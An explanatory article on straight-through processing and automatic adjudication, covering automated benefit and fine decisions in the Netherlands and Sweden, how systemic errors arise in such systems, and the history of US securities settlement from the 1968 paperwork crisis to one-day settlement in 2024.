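# Straight-through processing and automatic adjudication: how organizations decide cases without a human

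## What it means to decide a case without a human

Straight-through processing means handling a transaction from entry to completion with no manual step. In automatic adjudication, a system approves, denies or prices a claim or an application without human review of that case. Banks, insurers, lenders and benefits agencies use one or both to settle trades, pay medical bills, grant credit and decide who qualifies for public money. The practice long predates the recent interest in artificial intelligence, and most of it runs on written rules. Swedish agencies have issued automated decisions since the 1970s, according to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020). In 2019, 13 of them made 121 million fully automated decisions, all without AI.

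### The vocabulary

A case is processed straight through when nobody has to type in data, move a file along or repair a mismatch, and it is adjudicated automatically when a computer makes the judgement. Either can occur without the other. When a computer compares a broker's record of a share sale with the buyer's and passes the trade on to settlement, it processes the trade straight through but adjudicates nothing, because there is no claim to judge. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes the opposite arrangement at the Dutch student-grant office of the late 1980s, where clerks typed paper forms into a computer, which then made the decision and printed it.

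"Straight-through processing" is a securities industry term, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave it a working definition in a rule in the Federal Register (2023). Under the rule, a trade-matching service facilitates straight-through processing when its procedures let users minimise or eliminate, as far as technology allows, manual entry of trade details and manual repair of errors and exceptions that could block settlement. An exception is a case that the system stops and sends to a person. The SEC accepted that human intervention is sometimes necessary or prudent, but expected matching services to try to make it rarer.

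Health insurers usually say "auto-adjudication", though *Claims Automation for Health Plans*, from the software firm FICO, also applies "straight-through processing" to medical claims. Lenders speak of automated underwriting, and government auditors speak of automated decisions. Contracts differ on what auto-adjudication covers. In one clause in Law Insider's *auto-adjudicate definition*, it means claims "adjudicated without human intervention". In another, about an insurer's advance approval of treatment, it means a near-real-time determination to "approve, deny or pend". To pend a request is to set it aside, often for a person to review, so the second definition can include cases that the first leaves out.

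Managers in all these industries want to know how much of the work gets through untouched. The touchless rate is the share of cases completed with no human intervention:

touchless rate = cases completed with no human intervention ÷ all cases completed in the same period

*Claims Auto-Adjudication Rate*, from the benchmarking firm OpsDog, defines the rate for health insurance as the number of claims a system approved or denied automatically divided by the number of all claims adjudicated. Because denials count, a system that automatically denied every claim would score 100 percent. In the securities industry, the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), whose subsidiary matches the details of institutional trades, tracks several measures in its *Central Matching Service Provider (“CMSP”) Annual Report*, including the share of trades that investors or their agents affirm (confirm as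 correct) by a deadline and the share of records that someone submitted by hand.

### One application, step by step

Suppose a student applies for a means-tested grant. The case is invented, but its parts come from real systems.

She starts at a web form, which asks for her name, identity number, course and parents' names. Some checking happens at this intake stage, because the form rejects a date field that is blank or contains a word. The Swedish agencies build such controls into their online services and run further automatic controls in the systems behind them. The later controls check format first: whether the identity number has the right number of digits, and whether she has attached proof of enrolment.

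Next the system checks what she entered against outside records, looking her up in the population register and fetching her parents' income from the tax authority. The Dutch student-grant agency was building links to both sources when Bovens and Zouridis wrote about it.

The rules for the grant itself apply only after that. Suppose the full grant is 300 euros a month for parental income up to 40,000 a year, and falls by one euro for every 100 of income above that, reaching zero at 70,000. Her parents earned 52,000, so the reduction is 120. The system records an award of 180 a month, adds it to the next payment file and prints a letter, without anyone having read her application.

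A medical claim takes much the same path. The consultancy EY describes an engine that India's National Health Authority uses for hospital claims in EY's *Reimagining healthcare through AI powered claims adjudication*. It verifies that the mandatory documents are there, checks that they are complete and authentic, confirms that the details of the beneficiary agree, and tests the claim against clinical logic. (EY calls the engine both "rule-based" and "AI-powered", so the label alone tells a reader little about how such a system works.)

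A check can fail at any of these points. If the student's name does not match the register, the system can stop and put the case in a queue for a caseworker. Some cases go to a person even though no check has failed. FICO explains that health plans hold claims for review because a patient's condition is unusual or because an analysis points to possible fraud. The Swedish agencies select cases for manual checks using sampling criteria that apply to everyone. But sending a case to a person is a design choice. The same failed match could instead trigger an automatic rejection, and the student could then reach a person only by objecting after the letter arrives.

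### What "fully automated" can mean

Deciding a case without a human most commonly means that no one looks at the case before the decision. The touchless rate measures how often this happens. Under the Dutch student grant system of the late 1980s, for example, a person assessed an application only if the student lodged a formal objection.

In a stricter sense, a case is decided without a human only if no one can intervene before the decision takes effect. If the grant system writes its payment file at noon and the bank collects it at midnight, a supervisor has twelve hours to halt the run, even though nobody reads the applications. When a card is refused at a shop till, the refusal takes effect at once, so no one can stop it. The power to intervene may also exist mainly on paper. Bovens and Zouridis report that by the early 1980s Dutch grant officers were still formally responsible for every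 award, but in practice pressed a button to accept whatever the computer proposed. Such an office could truthfully have said that an official approved each case, even though the computer in effect decided it.

When banks, insurers and benefits agencies decide a case without a human, they generally delegate only the individual decision to software, and people still control the rules. Some people write the statute, the insurance policy or the credit policy, others turn it into code, and either group can change its work. Even where a lending decision relies on a statistical score, someone chooses the score below which the lender refuses an application.

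Organizations can still fail to review the rules that decide cases. The Swedish National Audit Office examined parental benefit, income tax and learner's driving permits, and found that the three agencies in charge worked systematically to keep their IT systems functioning correctly but monitored their fully automated decisions only to a limited extent. The auditors concluded that the agencies lacked a good enough framework for detecting and correcting wrong decisions. Testing whether a program runs as intended does not show whether people received what the law entitles them to.

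### From the street to the system

Bovens and Zouridis argue that when officials no longer judge cases, their discretion moves elsewhere rather than disappearing. They trace this change through three kinds of organisation.

The political scientist Michael Lipsky coined the term "street-level bureaucracy" for organizations whose officials deal with citizens directly and have substantial discretion over what each one gets. The old Dutch grant office worked this way. Its officers judged whether a student was gifted enough and poor enough, estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts, and sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were doing. They could also be capricious. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

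The screen-level bureaucracy developed gradually from this office. In the mid-1960s computers began to store files and print decisions. Automating one step forced the office to standardise the steps before it. A template for the decision letter required fixed categories of case, which in turn required fixed questions. By the early 1980s officers had little left to do but press a button. In 1986 a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment in detail, and form processors replaced the officers.

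In a system-level bureaucracy the form processors go too. Applicants enter their own data, other agencies supply the rest, and the remaining staff design and maintain systems, manage production, or answer questions and objections. Bovens and Zouridis compare the three types on several points, among them these:

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human interference with individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
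| Role of information technology | Supportive | Leading | Decisive |
| Backbone of the organisation | Case managers | Production managers | Systems designers |
| Discretion in applying the law | Ample | Little | None |

The boundaries between the levels are less clear than the table suggests. After 1986, officials' only contribution to a grant decision was typing, yet the office still counts as screen-level, with "partial" human interference. The later move to the system level removed the typists, but the people who exercised judgement had already gone. Automatic adjudication therefore began while the office was still screen-level, and straight-through processing became possible only when students could send in their data electronically.

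Dutch speeding fines changed much faster. Until 1990 a police officer stopped the car and might settle for a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge had the final say. From 1990 cameras photographed number plates, police staff loaded the data, and a central collection agency's computers issued the fines with no human intervention. An official considered the case only if the driver appealed to the public prosecutor. A driver who proved that a traffic sign had been absent could previously get a smaller fine, but the new law made no exception for a missing sign, and the computer applied it exactly. Bovens and Zouridis regard this rigidity as a new form of arbitrariness, and propose hardship clauses that would let citizens have such facts considered again.

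On their account, the discretion passed to the people who build the systems. Statutes contain vague terms, but a program needs exact ones, so a designer has to pick a definition. The designers of the Dutch grant system had to do this for the rules on students' travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected their reading. The Swedish agencies likewise identified the translation of legislation into code as a critical factor in getting automated decisions right. This blurs the line between delegating the decision and keeping the policy. A designer's misreading of a travel rule affects every student in the country rather than one officer's caseload, so it in effect becomes policy.

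An automated system cannot look out of the window to see who came by car, but this does not show that the officers decided better. Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, whose research Bovens and Zouridis cite, found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems supported them fully. Most of the errors occurred where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suspect that the screen-level office, where a human is only partly involved, may be the worst of the three. Their own evidence comes from two Dutch agencies, and they confine the argument to large organisations that process thousands of cases under a legal framework. They expect the change to come most easily where the law has an if/then form.

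An older measure comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), an engineering report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Its ten levels run from a human doing the whole job to a computer doing it and deciding whether to tell anyone. The Dutch officer with his button belongs at level five, where the computer carries out its choice if the human approves. Most automatic adjudication belongs at level seven, where the computer acts and then tells staff, or level eight, where it tells them only if they ask.

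### Two ways to be wrong

An automated decision can be wrong because of an isolated bad input. Suppose a clerk at the tax authority transposes two digits and records the income of the student's parents as 25,000 euros instead of 52,000. The system applies the rules correctly to the wrong income and awards her 300 euros a month instead of 180, but the next applicant's award is correct.

A systemic error is a fault in a rule, a data feed or a program that causes the same mistake in every case it affects. Suppose the tax record is right, but a programmer has entered the lower income threshold as 30,000 instead of 40,000. The student now gets 80 euros a month, as does everyone whose parents have the same income, and every family with an income between 30,000 and 70,000 loses something. If 500 such applications arrive each working day, the office makes 10,000 wrong decisions in four weeks. The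 online guide *Claims adjudication and accuracy* describes a similar error in health insurance, where someone enters a deductible (the amount a patient pays before cover begins) into the claims system as $2,000 instead of the $2,500 in the plan document. Every claim that depends on the figure then comes out wrong until somebody corrects it.

Human offices can make systemic errors too, for instance when everyone follows the same mistaken manual. But an officer who misreads a rule usually sits near colleagues who read it correctly, and they may notice that they decide like cases differently. A faulty program makes the same mistake in all like cases, so there is no discrepancy to notice. No check fails, so no exception reaches a caseworker, and the touchless rate stays as high as before. Some faults are even harder to see because they affect only part of the caseload. If a health insurer's system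 miscounts what patients have already paid towards their yearly limit, the mistake in any one claim depends on earlier claims, and a reviewer has to work through those to find it.

Isolated and systemic errors also need different repairs. To fix an isolated error, someone corrects one record and recalculates one award. A successful appeal against a systemic error may do only that, leaving the fault in place for everyone who did not appeal. To fix the systemic error itself, the organisation has to correct the rule and review every case in which it was used. The number of cases depends largely on the detection lag, which is the time between the first wrong decision and someone recognising the error as systemic.

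## Securities settlement, 1967 to the 1980s: from paper certificates to book entry

Settlement is the exchange of shares for money after a buyer and seller have agreed on a price. It requires no judgment, so in principle a machine could do all of it, but in the 1960s clerks did most of it. Wells (2000) reports in *Certificates and Computers*, a history of the period, that member firms of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) employed 28,000 clerical workers in May 1968, and that the exchange thought the firms needed 9,000 more.

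### A trade on paper

Owning a share normally meant holding a certificate, or having a broker hold one. To sell, the owner signed the certificate before a notary and sent it to a broker, who delivered it to the buyer's side. The certificate then went to the company's transfer agent, usually a large bank, which recorded the new owner and issued a new certificate. Certificates for more than 100 shares were rare, so someone who bought 500 shares usually received five certificates. A purchase or sale could take up to 68 steps, according to Wells. *Securities Depositories Go Way Back*, a history by the depository that later took over the work, says up to 100 people handled each certificate.

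The broker also kept two sets of books, one for cash and one for securities. The securities book had to balance separately for every issue, since a surplus of 100 General Motors shares could not make up for a shortage of 100 Ford shares. The two books had to agree at the end of each day.

This worked at five million shares a day, the NYSE's volume in 1965. A study for the exchange that year forecast ten million by 1975, but trading reached ten million in 1967 and passed twelve million in 1968. Brokers had some reason not to prepare for such growth, because volume had never risen three years in a row between the 1880s and the 1960s. When a boom ended, a firm could lay off clerks, but it would be left with a mainframe that had cost up to $1 million.

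As the clerks fell behind, trades began to fail. A settlement fail is a trade whose securities or cash do not arrive on the due date. The due date was four days after the trade until February 1968, when it became five. The NYSE first surveyed the problem systematically in April 1968 and found that its members had $2.67 billion of fails, almost $500 million of them at least a month old. The total peaked at $4.12 billion that December. Many customers would not pay until they had the certificate, so a broker who had already paid for the shares had to borrow in the meantime.

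To give the clerks more time, the exchanges closed 90 minutes early on nine days in August 1967, and all the equity markets shut on Wednesdays from June 1968 to the end of the year. According to DTCC's *The Story of The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation*, William Jaenike, who then worked at the American Stock Exchange and later ran the depository, thought the closures only pushed the volume into the remaining hours. The NYSE traded a record 2.93 billion shares in 1968, with 12 percent fewer trading hours than in 1967.

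### Computers on top of bad records

By late 1968 most firms had decided they needed computers. NYSE members spent $28.5 million on them in 1966 and $100 million in each of 1969 and 1970. A computer could post entries and balance books far faster than a clerk, but it could not correct records that were already wrong. Some firms installed systems before testing them properly. Firms often stopped keeping manual records when the computer went live, and a few dismissed their senior clerks, so they had no backup when the new system failed.

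McDonnell & Co., with more than 50,000 customers, spent $3 million on a system that was due in the summer of 1968 and did not work. By the end of the year the firm had 4,500 errors in customer accounts and $9 million of securities whose owners it could not identify. At Goodbody & Co., the fourth-largest broker, a computer fault hid about $7.5 million of liabilities until the firm's accountants found them in the autumn of 1970. Goodbody was already short of capital, and Merrill Lynch took it over at the end of the year.

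More than 100 NYSE member firms, about a sixth of the total, disappeared through merger or liquidation in 1969 and 1970. Almost every firm that failed had serious confusion in its back office, and the NYSE's president, Robert Haack, estimated that record-keeping problems accounted for 90 percent of what the exchange spent liquidating the ten firms that had failed by mid-1970. According to DTCC, the exchange later told Congress that firms had hastily applied computers to operations that nobody had adequately analysed. Firms were also short of money, because commission income fell 21 percent in 1969 and partners withdrew capital when their firms most needed it.

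### One number for each security

A computer can match a delivery with a purchase only if both sides identify the security in the same way. About a million issues existed in the 1960s, most of them municipal bonds, and many issuers had similar names. Jaenike recalls in *Former DTC Chairman and CEO William F. Jaenike writes about…* that the confusion produced huge numbers of wrong deliveries and wrong computer entries.

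New York's clearing banks considered a standard code for securities in 1960 but decided that the problem was national, according to *BASIC Interindustry Teamwork* (Bevis, 1974). They passed it to the American Bankers Association, which set up the Committee on Uniform Security Identification Procedures (CUSIP) in 1964. The code, named after the committee, is a nine-character identifier made up of letters and digits (CUSIP Global Services, 2021).

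After the numbers were issued, firms were slow to use them, because the firm sending a delivery had to look up and write down a number that only the receiving firm needed. Standard & Poor's, which had spent years compiling a directory of the codes, could not sell enough copies and by late 1970 was in danger of having to stop. The industry's governing bodies responded by making the number mandatory for every delivery, on paper or by computer, with a deadline of April 1972.

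### Keeping the certificate still

The other obstacle was the certificate, which someone had to carry however good the computers were. To address this, the NYSE created the Central Certificate Service (CCS). Brokers deposited their certificates in its vault, and CCS registered them in its own name. When one broker owed another 100 shares of Ford, CCS subtracted 100 from the first broker's account and added 100 to the second's. In this method, called delivery by book entry, the certificate stays in the vault and the transfer agent has nothing to do, because CCS is still the owner on the company's register.

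Germany had a securities depository long before the First World War, and in 1937 a report to the NYSE recommended one for New York. From mid-1961 to early 1962, six years before the paperwork crisis, the exchange and three banks ran a pilot with 15 securities and 31 firms, and delivered 14 million shares without moving a certificate.

Running it on a large scale was harder. Jaenike told DTCC that CCS crashed at the first attempt. It began again in June 1968 with book-entry deliveries in four issues. By February 1969 it covered all 1,200 eligible NYSE issues, but the next month it had to stop taking new deposits and did not fully resume until August.

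These dates make it hard to credit CCS with ending the crisis. Fails fell from $4.12 billion at the end of 1968 to about $1.84 billion a year later, but CCS was closed to new deposits for much of that year. Volume had also eased, and brokers were working through their backlogs. Early 1971 was a better test because trading was heavier than in 1968. March was the busiest month in the NYSE's history up to then, yet fails fell slightly. By 1971, CCS's own managers estimated that the service had cut the number of certificates brokers handled by 75 percent, but brokers also had better computers and more accurate records.

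### Who held out

CCS at first served only brokers, but many of the certificates moved between brokers and the banks that held securities for pension funds, mutual funds and insurers. Most of these institutions could not or would not pay until they had the certificate. Brokers therefore had to withdraw certificates from CCS each day to deliver them to banks, which defeated much of the system's purpose.

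Banks and brokers blamed each other for the mess. Jaenike describes a call from Ralph Saul, president of the American Stock Exchange, to Walter Wriston, the head of First National City Bank. Saul complained that transfer agents, including Wriston's own bank, were taking two weeks to do a job that was supposed to take two days. Wriston said Saul was mistaken and invited him to look. They checked the dates on the backs of the certificates and found the job was taking three weeks.

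In March 1970 the heads of the exchanges and of the large New York banks formed the Banking and Securities Industry Committee (BASIC), with a retired accountant, Herman Bevis, as executive director. Others urged more radical solutions, such as abolishing the certificate. One consultant, Eli Weinberg, testified in 1971 that a depository would probably never handle much more than half of all transactions. Bevis's committee did not rule out abolition in the long run but doubted that it could bring relief soon. Jaenike later told DTCC that the debate on abolition lasted about 15 seconds because too many voters wanted their certificates.

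To get the banks to join, BASIC first offered them a compromise. A bank would accept delivery by book entry and then immediately tell CCS to have a certificate issued in the name of the bank's nominee. The bank still received a certificate, but brokers no longer had to make daily withdrawals, and the banks got used to the system. The banks also refused to put their securities into an institution in which they had no say, so BASIC proposed turning CCS into a trust company owned by its users. One of the NYSE's senior executives was reluctant to give up CCS, but he yielded under pressure, and the exchange received a multi-million-dollar payment for its investment. CCS became the Depository Trust Company (DTC) in May 1973, and the NYSE began selling its DTC shares to users in 1975.

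State law was slower to change. Many states required physical delivery before certain investors could pay, or required the securities to stay inside the state. Wyoming required them to be kept in "a strong iron box". In 1962, lawyers had begun seeking amendments to the commercial code that would make book entry a valid form of delivery. Another round of amendments in the early 1970s let someone other than an exchange own a depository. In 1980, 23 states still restricted how insurers or public pension funds could hold their securities.

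Congress was meanwhile considering whether to replace the private clearing houses and depositories. Senator William Roth proposed a federal corporation to do their work, and other senators asked whether a group of New York firms could represent the whole country. BASIC's *The Question of Further Federal Legislation to Regulate Depositories* treats this mostly as interference with a plan that was already working. Jaenike, looking back, suspects that fear of a federal takeover helped persuade the banks to join. The two views are compatible, since the industry could resent the threat and still respond to it. The Securities Acts Amendments of 1975 left the depository in private hands but made the Securities and Exchange Commission its main regulator.

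### Netting

Even with every certificate in one vault, there is no need to make a separate delivery for every trade. Suppose that three brokers trade the same stock on one day. A buys 1,000 shares from B, B buys 900 from C, and C buys 950 from A. If each trade settles separately, the firms deliver 2,850 shares. Netting replaces these deliveries with the difference between what each firm bought and what it sold:

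| Firm | Bought | Sold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 950 | Receives 50 |
| B | 900 | 1,000 | Delivers 100 |
| C | 950 | 900 | Receives 50 |

The results always sum to zero, because every share one firm buys is a share another sells. Here B delivers 100 shares, and A and C receive 50 each. The netting has to be multilateral, covering all the firms at once. Netting each pair separately would achieve nothing here, because no two firms traded with each other more than once.

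The example also suggests how fails could multiply. If none of the three firms has any of the stock to begin with, B can't deliver to A until it receives C's shares, C is waiting for A's, and A is waiting for B's. All three trades fail, and the firms report 2,850 undelivered shares, although the real shortage is the 100 that B sold and never had.

Before the crisis, the exchanges' clearing houses already compared the day's trades each evening and calculated the net amounts owed, but they still settled those amounts in paper. If B owed 50 shares each to A and C and had a single 100-share certificate, the transfer agent had to replace it with two 50-share certificates before A and C could receive their shares. With book entry, the depository just changes the share balances of A, B and C.

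Netting also did not reach most of the over-the-counter market, where several thousand dealers around the country traded by telephone. Their trades had no national clearing system, so most required delivery of a certificate, usually by post. Over-the-counter stocks accounted for up to 75 percent of the fails more than 30 days old. National clearing became practical only after the dealers' association launched the NASDAQ computer network in 1971, which brought the trade records together in one place. The first national clearing took place in 1972.

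The clearing houses also adopted continuous net settlement, in which the clearing corporation stands between the firms and carries unsettled balances forward to the next day. B owes its 100 shares to the corporation, and the corporation owes 50 each to A and C. If B delivers nothing that day and buys 60 shares the next, it then owes 40. In 1977 the clearing corporations of the two New York exchanges and the dealers' association merged into the National Securities Clearing Corporation, which worked alongside DTC.

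### Standards first, then machines

BASIC also tried to automate the certificate itself. Many brokers wanted it printed as a punch card, so that machines could count and sort their holdings. But the engraving that protected the card against forgery crushed its fibres, so the engraved part did not swell when the rest of the card absorbed moisture from the air. The rest swelled slightly, and the card buckled. When BASIC's staff ran a test deck at the offices of a broker who favoured the scheme, the cards flew out of the reader onto the floor.

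Standard paperwork proved more useful. Every broker had its own form for instructing a transfer agent, so clerks had to hunt for each item and key it in. When BASIC proposed uniform forms in 1971, many firms questioned the need for them and others recommended their own. BASIC went ahead anyway, with mandatory use due to begin in late 1972. It also published a format for sending transfer instructions on magnetic tape. Brokers and transfer agents each wanted the other side to convert first, and the deadlock lasted more than two years, until DTC wrote software that translated the brokers' various formats into one. The transfer agent's computer could then issue a certificate and update its register with almost no human involvement. Twenty years later, nearly all brokers' transfer instructions were automated.

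Before the clerk's step disappeared, the industry had agreed on how to identify each security, where to keep it and how to format the instructions. Brokers who bought computers in 1968 had none of these agreements. Persuasion alone rarely produced them, because a standard is of little use to a firm until other firms use it. DTC's electronic system for confirming institutional trades faced the same problem. It attracted about half of its potential users after 1973 and then stalled until an NYSE rule made it compulsory for most such trades from 1983.

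The value of securities at DTC grew from $305 billion to $4 trillion during the 1980s. When share prices crashed in October 1987, NYSE volume twice exceeded 600 million shares in a day, about fifty times the 1968 average. By its own account, DTC made book-entry deliveries worth $92 billion on the busiest day. But staff still handled paper in the vault. In the early 1980s, they had to pull a certificate and send it for transfer whenever a customer wanted one, and in 1986 DTC cut and presented some 35 million paper coupons to collect the interest on municipal bonds. Bonds issued without certificates for investors avoided this work. DTC began accepting them in 1982, and by the end of the decade they made up a quarter of new long-term municipal issues.

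## Securities settlement, 1990s to 2026: trade matching and the move to one day

By the end of the 1980s the Depository Trust Company (DTC) could deliver shares by changing two balances, but people still had to agree on what it should deliver. Agreement is hardest for institutional investors. A fund manager buys through one firm, keeps the shares at another and often splits a purchase among several funds, so at least three organisations need the same details before the trade can settle. They were still exchanging those details mainly by phone and fax at the turn of the millennium, according to Sharp's *The Long and Winding Road to T+1*, and in busy markets more than a tenth of trades could fail.

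### One trade, from order to delivery

Suppose a manager buys 100,000 shares at $20 for three funds. The broker executes the order as a single block. The manager then sends the broker an allocation, which divides the block into 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000 shares. The broker issues a confirmation for each fund, stating the security, quantity, price, commission and settlement terms. In the next step, called affirmation, the manager or its agent agrees that the confirmation is correct and the trade may settle. On the due date, DTC moves the shares from the broker's account to the account of the fund's custodian, the bank that holds its securities, and the custodian pays.

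Clerks used to handle each of these steps. They read out the allocation over the phone, typed it in at the other end and compared the confirmation with their own records. Electronic confirmation replaced the fax, but the broker still sent a message and waited for someone to check it.

Central matching removes the wait. The manager and the broker each submit their own record of the trade, and a computer compares the two. On CTM, the matching platform of DTC's parent company, DTCC, an unmatched trade becomes an exception. In the example, the manager's record might show a commission of 2 cents a share on the 30,000-share allocation, or $600, while the broker's shows 3 cents, or $900. The $300 difference stops the trade until someone at the two firms looks up the agreed rate. A rounding difference of a few cents could pass, because a matching service can apply tolerances.

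The broker also has to know where to deliver. Each fund has standing settlement instructions, which name its bank and account. CTM can add these from ALERT, a shared database of more than 17 million instructions. DTCC reports that in 2025 CTM did so automatically for about 98 percent of brokers' blocks and 89 percent of institutions' allocations.

In most countries a match is enough, but the United States also requires affirmation through a second DTCC system, TradeSuite ID. Under an optional workflow called Match to Instruct, a match on CTM triggers the affirmation and sends the trade to DTC, so a trade without exceptions can go from order to delivery without human involvement. Otherwise, the manager, the custodian or a prime broker (a broker that holds a client's securities as a custodian would) must affirm the trade.

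### Why regulators wanted a shorter cycle

Until 1995, US share trades normally settled five business days after the trade date, or T+5. The SEC adopted a three-day standard in 1993 that took effect in 1995, then cut it to two days in 2017 and one day on 28 May 2024.

The argument for each cut was that it would reduce the risk from default. If one side goes bankrupt before settlement, the other has to replace the trade at the new market price. The SEC's simplified model assumes that price changes on different days are independent and equally variable. If the variance of one day's return is σ², the variance over *t* days is *t*σ², and the standard deviation, a measure of the typical move, is σ√*t*. For a share with a daily standard deviation of 2 percent, the figure is about 4.5 percent over five days, 3.5 over three, 2.8 over two and 2 over one.

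A shorter cycle also leaves fewer trades outstanding. At any time, about two days' trades are awaiting settlement under T+2 and only one day's under T+1, so if a firm defaults, a given fall in prices costs the others about half as much. But firms have one day less to find and correct mistakes, a drawback the SEC acknowledged.

### The first T+1 plan

The Securities Industry Association (SIA), the brokers' trade body, began planning a move to T+1 in 1999. Its *T+1 Business Case Final Report* estimated that the move would cost $8 billion and then bring net benefits of $2.7 billion a year, more than half of them from the later stages of clearing and settlement.

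| Type of firm | Investment ($ million) | Net annual benefit ($ million) | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker-dealers | 5,400 | 2,094 | 2.5 years |
| Asset managers | 1,700 | 403 | 4.2 years |
| Custodians | 600 | 307 | 2 years |
| Infrastructure providers | 237 | −81 | None |

Asset managers faced the longest payback period of the firms that stood to gain. Sharp recalls that fund managers in particular resisted because they felt they would be paying to remove inefficiencies that others had caused.

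After the attacks of September 11, 2001, firms diverted money to backup sites and other continuity planning, and the SIA moved its target for one-day settlement (T+1) from June 2004 to June 2005, according to Investment Executive's *SIA delays target date for T+1*. In May 2002, the SIA reopened the question of whether to make the move at all. Finextra's *SIA to reevaluate securities industry move to T+1* lists the issues its board planned to examine, including whether the reduction in credit risk was worth the added operational risk of doing three days' work in one.

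Foreign investors usually bought dollars when they bought US shares, and an ordinary currency trade took two days to settle. Under T+3, the dollars arrived a day before payment for the shares was due. SIA's *T+1 White Paper* (2002) pointed out that under T+1 they would arrive a day late.

In July 2002 the SIA's board voted unanimously to drop the date for T+1 and concentrate on straight-through processing, Investment Executive reported. Its chairman, Allen Morgan, said the industry needed more effective straight-through processing before it could fully evaluate T+1. Finextra's *SIA postpones T+1; introduces new STP programme* also mentions shrinking technology budgets and uncertain evidence on costs and benefits. In a survey after the vote, described in Finextra's *STP spending maintained but firms split on risk of T+1*, 53 percent of executives opposed making T+1 mandatory and 47 percent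 supported it.

A firm could expect to recover its costs in two and a half years only if the others converted too. The SEC later described this as a coordination problem, because an investor that speeds up its own matching gains little while its brokers and the clearing system stay slow. In 2002 the SEC had not ordered anyone to convert, so each firm had a reason to wait.

The Global Straight Through Processing Association, formed in 1998 to standardise cross-border settlement, launched a shared matching system in September 2002 and collapsed three months later. Sharp blames politics, money and commercial conflicts. The collapse came too late to explain the July vote, but it left matching to Omgeo, a joint venture between DTCC and Thomson Financial that became DTCC's current matching business.

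### Setting the date first

Progress was slow under Morgan's approach of putting straight-through processing before a shorter settlement cycle. In 2011 investors or their agents affirmed 45 percent of trades on the trade date, and the share had reached only about 68 percent when the SEC adopted its T+1 rule in early 2023. This time the SEC set the date for the shorter cycle, and firms had to prepare for it.

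The SEC adopted Rule 15c6-2, on same-day affirmation, to support the move to one-day settlement. A broker must either sign agreements with the other parties to a trade or maintain written procedures designed to complete allocation, confirmation and affirmation "as soon as technologically practicable" and by the end of the trade date. A broker that chooses procedures must set target times, plan for late counterparties and measure its completion rates. Investment advisers must keep records of the process. The rule sets no minimum rate, but DTCC recommended that the industry affirm at least 90 percent of trades by 9 pm on the trade date, when DTC would stop accepting affirmations for normal processing. Under T+2, the cutoff had been 11:30 the next morning.

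At the end of 2023 the industry was far from that target. Firms affirmed 69 percent of trades by 9 pm in December and 73 percent in January, according to a DTCC statement in Markets Media's *Same-Day Affirmation Needs to Rise Before T+1* (2024). DTCC (2024) reported a rate of 94.55 percent for 29 May, the day after the switch. The rate had risen by more than 20 points in four months, about as much as in the previous twelve years.

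The affirmation rate rose most where managers or custodians affirmed trades themselves, from 51 to 84 percent between January and 29 May, while the rate for trades affirmed automatically after a match rose from 92 to 97.5 percent. So a good part of the improvement probably came from people doing the same job sooner. Before the change, DTCC had offered managers who still worked manually a cheaper package of automated services, but few took it.

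### What matching services must report

Rule 17Ad-27, which the SEC adopted with the T+1 rule, applies to central matching services and contains the agency's working definition of straight-through processing. A matching service controls only some of the steps between execution and settlement, so the rule covers the steps where its users enter trade details and complete allocation, confirmation, affirmation or matching.

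Each matching service must have written policies reasonably designed to facilitate straight-through processing. The SEC expects these policies to cover what counts as a match, what tolerances apply and why any remaining manual process is necessary. According to the SEC, manual work persists because no automated system exists for a task, a user has not adopted the available system, or the system has rejected an input that someone must then resolve.

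The service must also file a public report within 60 days of the end of each year. The report gives monthly counts of trades, allocations, confirmations and cancellations, the share of confirmations affirmed on the trade date, the share matched and confirmed automatically, and measures of manual processing. It also describes the past year's progress and the next year's plans. The rule does not set a minimum touchless rate.

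According to DTCC's report for 2025, users typed fewer than 0.02 percent of allocations and 0.15 percent of confirmations into CTM's web interface. These figures measure only how records enter the system, so a trade can count as automated even if people later repair it by phone. On 7 April 2025, CTM processed more than 3.7 million transactions without disruption, nearly twice its daily average for 2024.

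Firms using the main automatic workflow had 99.55 percent of their trades affirmed by 9 pm in 2025, compared with about 89 percent for manual affirmation. Automation may not account for the whole gap, because the slower group includes many foreign managers and custodians. DTCC also counts every affirmation made outside its own automatic workflows as manual, so software may be making some of the affirmations in that group.

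DTCC wanted to replace affirmation with a single match before settlement. In 2025 it consulted its clients, who agreed in principle but had other priorities, already had high affirmation rates and faced no order from a regulator. DTCC shelved the idea and instead plans to rebuild the existing system by the end of 2029.

### Faster affirmation, about as many fails

DTCC's *Equities by the Numbers* (2026) compares May 2024, which it treats as the last month before T+1, with April 2026. The National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC) fail rate covers netted trades, and the DTC fail rate covers deliveries outside that netting.

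| | May 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trades affirmed by 9 pm on the trade date | 88.39% | 94.80% |
| Fail rate, NSCC | 2.00% | 2.14% |
| Fail rate, DTC | 2.83% | 3.01% |

This could be seen as disappointing, because firms affirmed many more trades on time but slightly more deliveries failed. In 2010 Omgeo had called same-day affirmation a prerequisite for a shorter settlement cycle, partly because it would reduce fails, but the figures show no such reduction.

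The other reading is that keeping fails level was an achievement, because firms had half as long to prevent them. The time allowed for affirmation shrank even more, from nineteen and a half hours to five for a trade made at the 4 pm close. About 72 percent of the blocks sent to CTM on the trade date in 2025 arrived between 4 and 7 pm, so most of the work falls within those five hours.

The second reading is more persuasive, though the figures cannot prove it. The increases in fails are small compared with the differences between DTCC's figures. In 2024 DTCC put the average May fail rate for DTC deliveries outside netting at 3.24 percent, but its later comparison put it at 2.83 percent. Measured from the higher figure, the rate has fallen. The two figures may use different definitions or count different days, but either way a change of less than 0.2 percentage points is weak evidence that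 settlement got worse.

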